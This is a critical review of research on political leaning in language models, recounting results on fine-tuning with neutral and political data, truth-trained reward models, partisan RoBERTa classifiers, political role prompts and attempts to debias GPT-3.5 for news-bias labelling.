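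Zhang and colleagues ran no task benchmark, and scores for grammar and relevance would not measure accuracy even if they were reliable. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, a version of GPT-4.1 trained on false food-safety advice still wrote fluent replies to users' questions, but its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by 16.2 percentage points. Similarly, a model trained with InhibitFT might write grammatical, relevant answers about crime but be worse than before at judging whether a news article about crime is slanted.

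## Political shifts after training on non-political data

A language model's score on a political questionnaire can change after training on film reviews, mathematics problems or scientific papers. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal and colleagues (2025) found that such neutral data shifted the scores of four open models about as often as political data did. They concluded that the political content of the training data makes no difference. But other figures in their appendix show that models trained on neutral data usually ended up with clearly different scores from those trained on political data, which contradicts this conclusion. The neutral shifts are still a problem for experiments that treat a changed score after fine-tuning as a changed leaning.

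### Eight datasets and 2,693 questionnaires

Kamal and colleagues used Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 3 4B and Falcon3 7B, a model from Abu Dhabi. They trained each one on four tasks, with a neutral and a political dataset for each task:

| Task | Neutral data | Political data |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Film reviews, labelled positive or negative | News articles, labelled left, centre or right |
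| Conversation | General-purpose chats | American voters' conversations with language models about politics |
| Question answering | Mathematics problems | Political question-and-answer sessions |
| Summarisation | Scientific papers | News reports on political topics |

Including the untuned original, there were nine versions of each model. Each version took the Political Compass Test 80 times, using ten wordings of the instruction and eight combinations of decoding settings, which control how software picks words from the model's probabilities. The researchers discarded any test in which a version failed to answer even one proposition, for example because it wrote unrelated text. That left 2,693 of the planned 2,880 tests.

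They then compared each tuned version's average score with the original's and counted a shift as significant if its p-value was below 0.05, meaning that a gap at least this large would arise less than one time in 20 if there were no real difference. Training on neutral data significantly shifted Llama 3's social score in 100% of the tasks, and training on political data did so in 75%. For its economic score, the figures were 75% and 50%.

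Two of the published percentages don't match the p-values in the appendix. Neutral data shifted Llama 3's economic score in all four tasks (100%, not 75%), and political data shifted Falcon's social score in only two (50%, not 75%). The table below is a recount. The "gap" columns give the number of tasks in which the neutral-trained and politically trained versions differed significantly from each other. Mistral has only three tasks because the appendix has no question-answering row for it.

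| Model | Social, neutral data | Social, political data | Social, gap | Economic, neutral data | Economic, political data | Economic, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Falcon3 7B | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Mistral 7B | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
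| Total | 14 of 15 | 11 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 11 of 15 | 10 of 15 | 12 of 15 |

Neutral data therefore caused significant shifts slightly more often than political data did.

### Does the political content matter?

A count of significant shifts leaves out their size and direction. General-purpose chats moved Llama 3's social score 0.77 points towards the authoritarian end, while political conversations moved it 1.48 points towards the libertarian end. Each counts as one significant shift, so the two datasets look alike in the published comparison, although the resulting models are 2.25 points apart. (The appendix doesn't explain the signs of its differences, but the researchers' counts of changed answers imply that a negative difference is a move to the right or towards the authoritarian end.)

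Comparing the two tuned versions directly is a better test of whether the data matters, and 25 of these 30 comparisons are significant. Kamal and colleagues also gave the models 8 Values, a similar online questionnaire that scores four axes from 0% to 100%. On three of these axes (equality against markets, nation against globe, and liberty against authority), 35 of the 48 direct comparisons are significant.

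The results do support a weaker version of their claim, that political data did not cause larger shifts overall. The average shift in the social score, ignoring direction, was 0.83 points with neutral data and 1.01 with political data. On the economic axis, the averages were 1.26 and 1.24. The neutral-trained and politically trained versions were 1.26 points apart on the social axis and 1.45 on the economic axis, so on average they were further from each other than from the original model.

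Fine-tuning changed between 29% and 51% of Llama 3's answers, depending on the dataset, and general-purpose chats changed the most. Of the changes after those chats, 72% were to the right, whereas 74% of the changes after political conversations were to the left. Kamal and colleagues themselves observe that neutral data generally moved Llama 3 in the opposite direction to political data, which is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that content makes no difference.

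However, differences other than politics could explain these gaps, because each task has only one neutral and one political dataset. Film reviews and news articles also differ in style and in the number of labels, and mathematics problems have little in common with political question sessions besides the question-and-answer format.

### Eighty tests of a single training run

The p-values also make the evidence look stronger than it is, because the analysis treats the 80 tests of each version as independent when they are closer to repeats of the same few tests. The researchers found that decoding settings had very little effect on the scores. On 8 Values, the average scores of the untuned Falcon and Mistral were identical, apart from rounding error, at both temperatures (a setting for how random the word choice is) and at both settings for how many candidate words the software chooses from,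 so the eight combinations of settings were effectively two for these models.

In the worst case, all eight combinations give the same result, so each version has only ten distinct tests, one for each wording. The test statistic would then shrink by a factor of almost three. By a rough calculation, 16 of the 25 significant gaps between neutral-trained and politically trained versions would remain significant, including all six for Mistral but only one for Falcon.

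Even 80 independent tests would measure only one training run. A second run on the same data might end at a different political score, because the order of the examples and the starting values of the added LoRA matrices are usually random. Kamal and colleagues trained each model on the scientific papers three times, using different random seeds, and reported that the quality of the summaries did not vary significantly. They give no political scores for the repeat runs, so it is unclear how much of a one-point shift could be due to chance.

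Even the summary scores weren't always stable. Falcon's BLEU score, which measures how closely a summary's wording matches a reference summary, was 0.20 with one seed and 0.48 and 0.46 with the other two. Another table in the preprint gives 0.45 for the first seed, so the 0.20 may be an error. If it is correct, that run scored lower than the untuned Falcon, which scored 0.26.

### Better news labels, no common political direction

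Labelling news articles as left, centre or right is a media bias task, so this experiment measured accuracy and leaning in the same models. After training on the articles, the four models changed as follows:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Economic shift | Social shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.44 | 0.51 | 2.43 right | 0.20 authoritarian (not significant) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.44 | 0.85 | 3.29 right | 0.93 authoritarian |
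| Gemma 3 4B | 0.43 | 0.56 | 1.49 left | 2.00 authoritarian |
| Falcon3 7B | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.27 left (not significant) | 0.09 libertarian (not significant) |

The untuned models were not much more accurate than a constant classifier, which would score 0.33 if the three labels were equally common. All four improved after tuning, but their economic scores moved in different directions. Falcon's accuracy rose by 12 percentage points without a significant shift on either axis, which suggests that a model can get better at judging news without its questionnaire scores changing much. Mistral had the largest accuracy gain and the largest economic shift, but four models are too few to establish a connection between the two.

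A model's political leaning can also shift when its task performance drops. Training on film reviews lowered Llama 3's accuracy on that task from 97.6% to 94.3% and Mistral's from 93.2% to 92.4%, and both models' political scores changed significantly.

### Changed views or a disturbed questionnaire

Kamal and colleagues point out that people don't change their political answers after reading mathematical formulae. Models do, which they take as a reason to doubt these questionnaires. But training might really change a model's political leaning, because its pretraining text links some topics and styles with political views. The experiment in which training on answers favouring country music moved GPT-4.1 to the right suggests this can happen. Alternatively, training might change how the model handles the questionnaire, making it answer more erratically, agree with more statements whatever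 they claim, or become more willing to give an opinion.

Erratic answers pull scores towards the middle of the Political Compass Test. Most chat models start on the left and libertarian side, so this moves them to the right and towards the authoritarian end. Mistral's largest shifts after training on non-political data fit this pattern. Training on scientific papers moved its economic score 4.28 points to the right and its social score 2.24 points towards the authoritarian end, and training on general-purpose chats had nearly the same effect. On 8 Values, training on papers, chats or mathematics lowered its equality score by 18 to 21 percentage points and its liberty score by 9 to 13, and raised its nation and tradition scores. These shifts could mean that Mistral became conservative, or that it still leans left but its answers became more random.

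But randomness doesn't explain all of the shifts. All eight datasets made Falcon more libertarian, and all four political datasets moved Gemma's economic score to the left. If these models also started on the libertarian left, they moved away from the middle.

Sixteen tuned versions shifted significantly on both the economic score of the Political Compass Test and the equality score of 8 Values. In 13 of them, both scores moved to the same side, so the shift was not peculiar to one questionnaire. The other three, Gemma after news articles and both Gemma and Falcon after political question sessions, moved left on one questionnaire and right on the other, so it is hard to say that their economic views changed at all. The 13 agreements don't rule out erratic answers, which would pull both scores towards the middle.

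The strongest sign of disturbance comes from a check on a smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B. Kamal and colleagues ran it both at full precision and in a compressed form that stores each weight in four bits, as they had for the four main models. After training on film reviews, the compressed version moved 3.8 points towards the libertarian end and the full-precision version moved 4.1 points towards the authoritarian end. They describe the results as broadly consistent, but although both scores shifted, they shifted in opposite directions. The two versions may have started from different scores, and models of this size answer erratically. Still, if film reviews taught the model a political view, that view should not depend on how the software stores the weights.

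### Why sports teams changed political answers

In Terry's experiment, training a model to name a Southern or a coastal sports team as its favourite changed its political answers in similar ways. To examine individual answers more closely, Terry asked nine questions, chosen in advance, that the model had to answer with a digit from 0 to 9, and recorded the probabilities of the five most likely answers. These probabilities show which answer a model is most likely to give and how certain it is.

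The untuned Qwen2.5-32B put more than 95% of the probability on a single digit in eight of the nine questions. Both tuned versions spread it much more widely. Spreading alone can look like a change of opinion when the original answer is at the end of the scale. If a model that always answers 9 starts choosing a random digit a third of the time, its average falls from 9 to 7.5, so it seems less supportive even though it has learned nothing about the subject.

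Random digits can't explain all the changes. The untuned model rated its support for ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency, at 5, while both tuned versions often rated theirs at 0. Evenly distributed random digits would average close to 5 and would not favour 0.

Terry also asked the models to explain their scores, 50 times for each selected answer. After giving gay marriage a 1, the Southern version sometimes replied that it did not support gay marriage, sometimes that it had meant to answer 9, and sometimes that marriage equality was a basic human right. The coastal version explained one 9 for abortion with "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection". The tuned versions' explanations were about as confused even when their scores matched the original model's, whereas the original's explanations were nearly always coherent. This points at least partly to a general loss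 of coherence, not just to new political opinions.

Terry did not train a version on favourites without regional associations, such as colours. If that version had changed its political answers in the same way, the question format would be a more likely cause than sport.

### Training on true statements

Reward models, which score text for use in reinforcement learning, provide better evidence that non-political training can produce a consistent political lean. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, trained reward models to score correct statements above incorrect ones. They started from three sizes of Pythia, a family of base models with public training data, and used four datasets:

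- facts about people, places and things from Wikipedia
- science questions
- questions designed to elicit false answers
- 4,000 obvious truths and falsehoods written by GPT-4 and Gemini

The researchers tested the trained models on 13,855 pairs of statements written by GPT-3.5, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning view on the same topic. In one pair, the left-leaning view is that police reform is needed to address racism and excessive force, and the right-leaning view is that law enforcement deserves support and more power. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, the models gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. Larger models usually leaned further left.

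This design avoids two of the problems with the questionnaire experiments. Fulay and colleagues trained five versions of each combination on different splits of the data, so the result doesn't depend on a single run. A reward model also doesn't have to choose an option or follow an instruction, so it can't make the format errors a chat model might. Noise alone would be unlikely to make the scores favour the same side in 11 of 12 cases, although the cases aren't independent, since they share three base models and one set of test statements.

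One explanation the researchers considered was that the datasets contained political material. They searched for political keywords and checked the matches by hand. About 2% of the questions designed to elicit false answers had some political content, as did less than 1% of each of the other datasets. Only a few examples had a possible political leaning, such as a science question whose answer was that humans are mainly to blame for recent global warming. The researchers removed the political material they found before training the models, but the models still showed the lean.

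True statements might also share a writing style with left-leaning ones. If false statements and right-leaning statements both used "not" more often, for example, a reward model could penalise the word. To test this, the researchers trained simple classifiers that used only sequences of up to three words. The classifiers showed a similar political pattern for the statements written by GPT-4 and Gemini, so style may explain that case. They did not show it for the other three datasets. This is good evidence against an explanation based on individual words and short phrases, but a larger model could still pick up on tone or sentence structure.

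A third possibility is that the models learned during pretraining to associate certain political positions with factual or scientific writing. The results vary by topic, which fits this explanation better than a uniform preference for the left. According to the published regression, the truth-trained models favoured the left most strongly on labour unions, followed by LGBTQ+ rights and renewable energy. They favoured the right on the death penalty and, very slightly, on taxation.

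The test statements may also be responsible, because GPT-3.5 wrote them and may write more convincingly for the left. When Fulay and colleagues had a small Gemma model classify the statements, it gave the left-leaning ones an average 81% probability of being liberal and the right-leaning ones an average 65% probability of being conservative. The right-leaning statements were therefore less distinctive, at least to that model.

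These results don't show that left-wing positions are more accurate, because many of the pairs contrast two policy preferences, neither of which is simply true or false. A useful control would be to train the same models to prefer false statements. If learning about truth causes the lean, these models should favour the right. If they also favour the left, the cause is more likely to be the test statements or the base models.

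Reward models trained on ordinary human preferences also leaned left in all three cases the researchers tested. This suggests that reinforcement learning could contribute to the usual lean of chat models. But the researchers did not train a chat model with these reward models, so the size of that contribution is unknown.

### Controls for a debiasing experiment

Some fairly simple tests would help distinguish a change in political leaning from a general change in how a model answers questionnaires. One is to reverse each proposition. A model that agrees that the rich pay too much tax should disagree that they pay too little, and agreement with both does not indicate a view on tax. Another is to ask non-political questions with known answers in the same format. The Political Compass Test includes the proposition "Astrology accurately explains many things", and if a model starts agreeing with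 it after training on mathematics, that is probably not evidence of a shift to the right. The questions about jigsaw puzzles in the economics experiments on GPT-4.1 served a similar purpose.

Researchers should also measure political scores in repeat runs. This can take little computing time for small models. Fulay and colleagues estimate that their 60 training runs took about 20 hours in total on one graphics card.

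Researchers also need a model trained on neutral data for the same task, with a similar number of examples and the same settings. The effect of the political content is then

(*S*_political − *S*_untuned) − (*S*_neutral − *S*_untuned) = *S*_political − *S*_neutral

where *S* is the score on the chosen test. The untuned model's score cancels out, so the comparison that matters is between the two tuned models. This can reverse a result. Training Mistral to summarise political news moved its economic score 2.36 points to the right, which looks like a conservative effect. Training it to summarise scientific papers moved it 4.28 points to the right. Compared with this control, the political news moved Mistral 1.92 points to the left.

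Training one version of a model to the left and another to the right, as Chen and colleagues did, can partly replace a neutral control trained on non-political data, because a general disturbance from fine-tuning would tend to move both versions the same way. Training towards the centre provides no opposite version for comparison, so it depends more on a neutral control to distinguish successful debiasing from damage to the model.

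## Partisan models tested on misinformation and hate speech detection

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) tested whether political leaning changes how well a model does a job. They trained left-leaning and right-leaning copies of one model to detect hate speech and misinformation. The copies were almost equally accurate overall, but they made different mistakes. Debevc and colleagues later gave much newer models political roles in the prompt. The roles had a modest effect on hate speech detection and a larger one on a small test of reading comprehension.

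### Four partisan copies of one model

Feng and colleagues used RoBERTa, a small model from 2019 that learns by filling in hidden words. They continued its pretraining on four collections of text: left-leaning news, right-leaning news, posts from left-leaning Reddit forums, and posts from right-leaning Reddit forums. Before this training, they used a classifier to remove possibly hateful text, because they wanted to know how ordinary partisan writing affects a model.

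They then trained each copy, along with an unmodified RoBERTa, on the same labelled examples:

- **Hate speech:** two overlapping tasks, Hate-Identity (159,872 posts) and Hate-Demographic (276,872 posts), with about 30% of the posts labelled hateful in each
- **Misinformation:** 29,556 texts from a dataset based on the fact-checking site PolitiFact, about half of them labelled false

All five versions started from the same weights and were trained on the same task examples with the same settings. If the left-news and right-news versions perform differently, the cause must be the partisan text or chance variation between training runs. Comparing two companies' chatbots could not isolate the effect of partisan text, because they also differ in size, other training data and much else.

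The design isolates the effect of the training text, but the two sides' texts differ in more than politics. For example, the right-leaning Reddit collection contains about 47 million tokens and the left-leaning one about 35 million. Feng and colleagues also trained copies on centrist news and non-political forums, but they gave those copies only the Political Compass Test, so the two tasks have no neutral control.

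The partisan text changed RoBERTa's scores on that test, mostly by small amounts. Left-leaning Reddit posts had the largest effect, moving its social score from 2.97 to −3.03. On average, Reddit text shifted the social score by 1.60 points and the economic score by 0.61, while news shifted the social score by 0.64 and the economic score by 0.90.

### Overall accuracy

These are the balanced accuracies, in per cent:

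| Further pretraining | Hate-Identity | Hate-Demographic | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7 | 90.3 | 88.8 |
| Left news | 88.8 | 90.2 | 88.6 |
| Left Reddit | 88.8 | 90.0 | 87.8 |
| Right news | 88.5 | 89.3 | 86.5 |
| Right Reddit | 88.3 | 89.9 | 86.0 |

On hate speech, all the versions score within one percentage point of each other. The gap is wider on misinformation, where the right-leaning copies scored 2.3 and 2.8 points below the original and the left-leaning copies scored 0.2 and 1.0 points below it. Some of this loss may come from further pretraining on any text, whatever its politics, which a neutral control would have shown, but that would not explain why the right-leaning copies lost more.

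### Hate speech by target group

Feng and colleagues also broke the hate speech results down by the group that each post targets. They conclude that left-leaning copies are better at detecting hate speech against minorities, and that right-leaning copies tend to be better when the targets are dominant groups such as men and white people. The table averages their figures for the two left-leaning copies (L) and the two right-leaning copies (R), in per cent:

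| Target | Accuracy, L | Accuracy, R | Precision, L | Precision, R | Recall, L | Recall, R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.9 | 88.4 | 81.6 | 77.8 | 85.8 | 86.3 |
| Muslims | 89.9 | 89.0 | 81.4 | 78.1 | 85.8 | 87.4 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.1 | 88.7 | 82.2 | 78.6 | 84.0 | 83.9 |
| Jews | 89.7 | 89.4 | 81.9 | 79.3 | 85.2 | 88.6 |
| Asian people | 91.1 | 90.2 | 83.7 | 81.6 | 87.5 | 87.1 |
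| Latinx people | 91.2 | 89.6 | 84.2 | 79.9 | 87.5 | 88.1 |
| Women | 87.1 | 86.2 | 79.3 | 75.7 | 76.5 | 78.8 |
| Christians | 87.7 | 88.6 | 81.9 | 80.4 | 74.1 | 80.6 |
| Men | 85.9 | 85.3 | 78.7 | 76.1 | 72.4 | 74.1 |
| White people | 85.7 | 86.6 | 78.2 | 81.5 | 74.1 | 72.8 |

The left-leaning copies were more accurate on posts about women and all six racial, religious and sexual minorities, and the right-leaning copies were more accurate on posts about Christians and white people. The exception was posts about men, where the right-news copy was the most accurate of the four (86.9%) and the right-Reddit copy was the least accurate (83.7%). This is the largest accuracy gap between any two copies on any group, and both copies lean right, so the source of the training text can matter more than its politics.

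On average, the right-leaning copies caught slightly more of the hate speech against Black people, Muslims, Jews and Latinx people than the left-leaning copies did. They were less accurate because they also flagged more harmless posts. Recall divided by precision gives the number of posts flagged for every truly hateful one. For posts about Black people, this ratio is 1.05 for the left-leaning copies and 1.11 for the right-leaning ones. By this measure, the right-leaning copies flagged more posts about every group except white people.

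Feng and colleagues warn that a moderation system less sensitive to abuse of women would expose women to more of it. Sensitivity here means recall, and the right-leaning models had higher recall for abuse of women. Platforms using them would show users a little less of this abuse but would remove more harmless posts.

### How a total hides differences

The two news copies show how differences between groups can cancel out. Their overall balanced accuracy on Hate-Identity differs by only 0.3 points. But the left-news copy was 1.3 points more accurate on posts about Muslims and 1.8 points less accurate on posts about Christians. For a test set divided into groups,

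overall difference = Σ *w*_g · *d*_g

where *w*_g is group *g*'s share of the posts and *d*_g is the difference in accuracy for that group. If 60% of the posts were about Muslims and 40% about Christians, the overall difference would be 0.6 × 1.3 − 0.4 × 1.8 = 0.06 points. Anyone who saw only that figure would conclude that the two copies were interchangeable.

Accuracy can also hide differences between models, because it combines misses with false alarms. The left-news copy missed 26% of the hateful posts about Christians and the right-news copy missed 18%, though their accuracy differed by only 1.8 points.

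### Misinformation by news outlet

For misinformation, Feng and colleagues report accuracy on texts from five left-leaning and five right-leaning outlets. They conclude that each copy is stricter with the other side's media. Some of the gaps look large. On texts from the *Washington Examiner*, a conservative outlet, the left-Reddit copy scored 96.4% and the right-news copy scored 85.7%.

However, the percentages match whole numbers of texts, which makes it possible to work out how many there were. The *Washington Examiner* supplied 28, so the gap is 27 correct answers against 24. These are the totals for all ten outlets:

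| Further pretraining | Correct on left-leaning outlets (of 607) | Correct on right-leaning outlets (of 222) |
|---|---|---|
| Left news | 531 (87.5%) | 203 (91.4%) |
| Left Reddit | 524 (86.3%) | 199 (89.6%) |
| Right news | 538 (88.6%) | 195 (87.8%) |
| Right Reddit | 537 (88.5%) | 201 (90.5%) |

The right-leaning copies did better on left-leaning outlets, as Feng and colleagues claim, but only by 7 texts for the news pair and 13 for the Reddit pair. On right-leaning outlets, the left-news copy got 8 more texts right than the right-news copy, but the left-Reddit copy got 2 fewer right than the right-Reddit copy. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, and each row seems to come from a single training run, since the counts are whole numbers. These results are therefore weak evidence for the pattern, though it may be real.

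The right-leaning copies did clearly worse than the left-leaning ones on the full test set of 5,911 texts, but they gave slightly more correct answers on the 829 texts from the ten outlets. Their lower overall score must come mostly from the other texts, which Feng and colleagues do not break down.

One of their examples raises a doubt about the labels. The passage reports that crime in large American cities had fallen for two decades and criticises Donald Trump for suggesting otherwise. The dataset labels it fake, and both left-leaning copies classified it that way, while both right-leaning copies classified it as true. Feng and colleagues present this as a double standard about Trump's inaccuracies. But the passage disputes Trump's claim, so "true" is a reasonable answer and hardly favours him.

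### Combining the partisan copies

Because the copies make different mistakes, Feng and colleagues combined them into an ensemble, which pools their predictions. The ensemble reached a balanced accuracy of 90.2% on Hate-Identity, 91.8% on Hate-Demographic and 90.9% on misinformation. These scores are 1.5 to 2.1 points higher than the original RoBERTa's and higher than any single copy's.

Feng and colleagues credit the gain to the range of political perspectives, but they compare their ensemble only with single models. Ensembles usually beat their members even when the members differ only in their random starting values, because some of their errors cancel out. Showing that politics contributed would require a comparison with an ensemble of four ordinary RoBERta models, or of four that all lean the same way. Feng and colleagues also note that an ensemble takes more computation to run and may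 need people to settle disagreements.

They also propose choosing a leaning to suit the job, for example by training a model on text from communities critical of white supremacy to detect white supremacist posts. They support this by claiming that training on right-leaning text makes a model better at spotting inaccuracies in the *New York Times*. On the 158 *Times* texts, the right-leaning copies each got 137 correct and the left-leaning ones got 136 and 132, a difference far too small to justify choosing a model by its politics.

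### Political roles in newer models

RoBERTa is tiny by current standards, and developers now more commonly describe the task to a general-purpose model in a prompt. Debevc and colleagues tested this approach with the same eight models that they gave the Political Compass Test, four Gemma 3 and four Qwen 3 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Each model did the tasks with no role and in five political roles: libertarian left, libertarian right, authoritarian left, authoritarian right and centrist. The role was either a short label or a description of several sentences, and they again varied the wording of the prompts.

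For hate speech, Debevc and colleagues used 13,320 posts from the Hate-Identity data, half of them hateful, divided equally among the same ten target groups. They recorded the probability that a model gave to "hate" and counted a post as flagged if this was above 0.5. Changing the role or its wording moved the average probability by at most 0.13 (measured as a standard deviation). For every model except the smallest, the wording of the instruction had an effect of 0.06 to 0.10. They conclude that roles have a modest effect, given that the same roles can move a questionnaire score by several points.

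That conclusion rests on an average across all ten groups and both hateful and harmless posts. A role that made a model stricter about attacks on Christians and more lenient about attacks on Muslims might barely change that average. The study breaks down results by target group only for the models without a role, so it can't show whether roles produce the kind of group differences that Feng and colleagues found.

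Other evidence suggests that they can, at least when the targets are political groups. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B flagged more posts as hate speech in left-leaning roles than in right-leaning ones, whichever political group the posts targeted. Elsewhere in the experiment, the effect depended on the target. Models were more likely to flag attacks on their role's own side and less likely to flag attacks on the other. An overall average would hide this second pattern. It seemed stronger in larger models, though the models also differed in design.

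### Differences between groups without a role

Even without a role, the models in Debevc and colleagues' study separated hateful posts from harmless ones much better for some target groups than for others. The study measured this with AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen hateful post a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. Unlike precision and recall, AUC does not depend on the threshold for labeling a post hateful. The eight models averaged 0.69 on posts about LGBTQ+ people and 0.67 on posts about Christians, but only 0.58 for Black people and 0.57 for women. Every model did worst on posts about either Black people or women.

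A fixed threshold of 0.5 also affects groups differently. Gemma 3 27B caught 96% of the hateful posts about LGBTQ+ people with a precision of 0.59. Because half of the posts were hateful, it must have flagged about two-thirds of the harmless ones. Among posts about women, it caught 59% of the hateful ones and flagged a little under half of the harmless ones.

These models are poor at detecting hate speech overall. Gemma 3 27B's balanced accuracy, calculated from the published precision and recall, ranges from about 56% to 68% depending on the group, while the fine-tuned RoBERTa reached 89% on the full version of the data. On balanced data, a classifier that labels everything "hate" has an F1 of 0.67, and for six of the ten groups, none of the eight models beat that. For accurate hate speech detection, training a model for the task is likely to matter far more than adjusting its politics.

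### Roles that reduce accuracy

The second task was to decide whether a debate topic is positive or negative towards its target. A motion to abolish a tax, for example, is negative towards the tax, whatever the reader thinks of it. A political role should therefore make no difference to the correct answer, but it did. Compared with using no role, accuracy averaged over the eight models changed as follows:

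| Role | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Libertarian (left and right) | −11.7 |
| Right (libertarian and authoritarian) | −11.1 |
| Left (libertarian and authoritarian) | −9.9 |
| Authoritarian (left and right) | −9.3 |
| Centrist | −2.6 |

Left-wing and right-wing roles did almost equally badly. The gap between authoritarian and libertarian roles is also small enough to be due to chance. Debevc and colleagues suggest that a strong role pulls a model towards the role's opinion of the issue and away from what the text says. The centrist role's result supports this explanation, because that role also added political instructions to the prompt but reduced accuracy only slightly. A non-political role, such as a gardener, would be a useful further control.

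Even when given no role, the models did badly on topics such as voter photo ID and abstinence-only sex education, where the correct label contradicted their apparent opinion. They appear to have made the same mistake, basing the label on approval or disapproval of the target instead of on the motion.

However, the test has only 30 topics, and the models did poorly on it. Nineteen topics are positive, so always answering "positive" gives an accuracy of 63%. Without a role, the eight models averaged about 64%, as calculated from the published precision and recall. The political roles lowered this to a little over 50%, close to guessing. A drop this large across several models is unlikely to be an accident of prompt wording, but it may not occur on tasks the models do well.

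### Trained leanings and prompted roles

Giving a model a role shifted its economic score much more than Feng and colleagues' partisan text did. Gemma 3 12B scored −2.73 on the economic axis without a role, +6.94 as a supporter of laissez-faire economics and −7.42 as a Marxist. Left-leaning and right-leaning news moved RoBERTa's economic score by less than one point on average.

Assigning a role also works differently from training on partisan text. The role is an instruction the model reads just before it answers, and the model may treat it as a request to answer as that person would. A wrong label may then come from following the instruction, not from a loss of ability, and removing the role restores the original behaviour. RoBERTa's leaning was in its weights, and it was not prompted to make partisan judgements. But it was then trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples, which may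 have overwritten much of what it had learned from partisan text. The small differences Feng and colleagues found remained after that training. A chat model fine-tuned on political answers and then used without task training falls somewhere between these two cases, and neither study tested one.

Models also do not always adopt the political leaning of the role they are given. The authoritarian-left role moved most models' economic answers to the left, but their answers on social questions were no more authoritarian than chance. The results for "authoritarian" roles therefore come partly from models that did not behave as authoritarians.

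### What follows for debiasing

The original RoBERTa and the left-Reddit copy had social scores six points apart, on opposite sides of the centre, but their balanced accuracy differed by less than 0.1 points on Hate-Identity and by 1.0 points on misinformation. A model's political position can therefore change considerably with little effect on its overall accuracy on these tasks.

Neither study found that moving a model towards the centre makes it more accurate. Feng and colleagues did not test their centrist copies on the tasks. In Debevc and colleagues' experiment, the centrist role was slightly less accurate than no role, although it made answers more moderate. With that role, Gemma 3 27B chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" on 21% of the economic propositions, down from 61%, while the share of its answers that leaned left fell only from 71% to 64%.

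The evidence is better for two narrower claims. Telling a model to adopt a strong ideology, on either side, can make it worse at interpreting a text. Training on partisan text can change which groups a classifier's mistakes affect, and whether those mistakes are misses or false alarms, without changing the overall error rate much. Reporting only overall accuracy in a debiasing experiment could therefore hide both an improvement and a new unfairness. The risk is greater when the task is to judge the leaning of news articles, because the model's politics could directly affect its labels.

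## Trying to debias GPT-3.5 for classifying news articles

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Bias in LLM-Based Bias Detection*, tried to reduce GPT-3.5's political leaning and measured how well it then classified news articles. They concluded that fine-tuning made the model more accurate but also more biased, while a one-sentence instruction removed most of the bias but made the model somewhat less accurate. Their results give little support to either conclusion. The fine-tuned version with the highest F1 scored exactly the same as a program that answers "left" for every article, and the instruction mostly made GPT-3.5 stop calling articles left or right.

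### Three articles about each event

The test articles come from FlipBias, a collection that Chen, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2018) built for *Learning to Flip the Bias of News Headlines*. They retrieved 6,447 articles about 2,781 events through AllSides, which usually links to one article from a left-leaning outlet, one from the centre and one from the right for each event. Lin and colleagues used the 1,022 events that had all three, 3,066 articles in total. Since every event contributes one article to each group, differences in subject matter can't explain differences between the groups.

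They also used ABP, a larger collection that Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues (2020) took from AllSides for *We Can Detect Your Bias*.

The prompt contained the full article and asked GPT-3.5 for an analysis followed by one of four labels: left, right, center or uncertain. It defined "center" as having no obvious political leaning, and "uncertain" as meaning that the model could not determine the orientation. On FlipBias, the untuned model answered as follows:

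| AllSides label | "Left" | "Centre" | "Right" | "Uncertain" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 8.4% | 60.5% | 4.0% | 27.1% |
| Centre | 1.5% | 58.9% | 2.4% | 37.3% |
| Right | 2.4% | 54.8% | 15.8% | 27.0% |

GPT-3.5 called 88% of the articles "centre" or "uncertain". Its answer matched the AllSides label for only 28% of the articles, while a classifier that always gave the same label would get a third right.

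### The Bias Tendency Index

To a left-leaning reader, articles may look further right than they are, so that a left-leaning article seems centrist and a centrist one seems right-leaning. Lin and colleagues built two scores on this idea:

BTI-1 = (left articles labelled "centre" ÷ all left articles) − (right articles labelled "centre" ÷ all right articles)

BTI-2 = (centre articles labelled "right" − centre articles labelled "left") ÷ all centre articles

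Positive values are supposed to indicate a left-leaning model and negative values a right-leaning one. For GPT-3.5 on FlipBias, BTI-1 is 0.605 − 0.548 = 0.06 and BTI-2 is 0.024 − 0.015 = 0.01. On ABP, the scores are 0.10 and 0.00. Lin and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 leans left, which agrees with Rozado's questionnaire results.

BTI-1 has a standard error of about 0.02 with 1,022 articles in each group, so a score of 0.06 is small but probably not due to chance. BTI-2 depends on roughly 25 centre articles labelled "right" and 15 labelled "left", and that difference could easily be due to chance.

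Lin and colleagues say the index assumes that the model's mistakes come from political bias, not from a general inability to judge articles. They also assume that the human labels are unbiased, and list this as a limitation. Both assumptions are doubtful here.

### Other reasons for lopsided mistakes

A model with no political leaning would also get a positive BTI-1 if the left-leaning articles were harder to recognise. For example, it might answer "left" or "right" only when the slant is obvious. If the slant is obvious in 16% of the right-leaning articles but only 8% of the left-leaning ones, the model will label a larger share of the left-leaning articles "centre".

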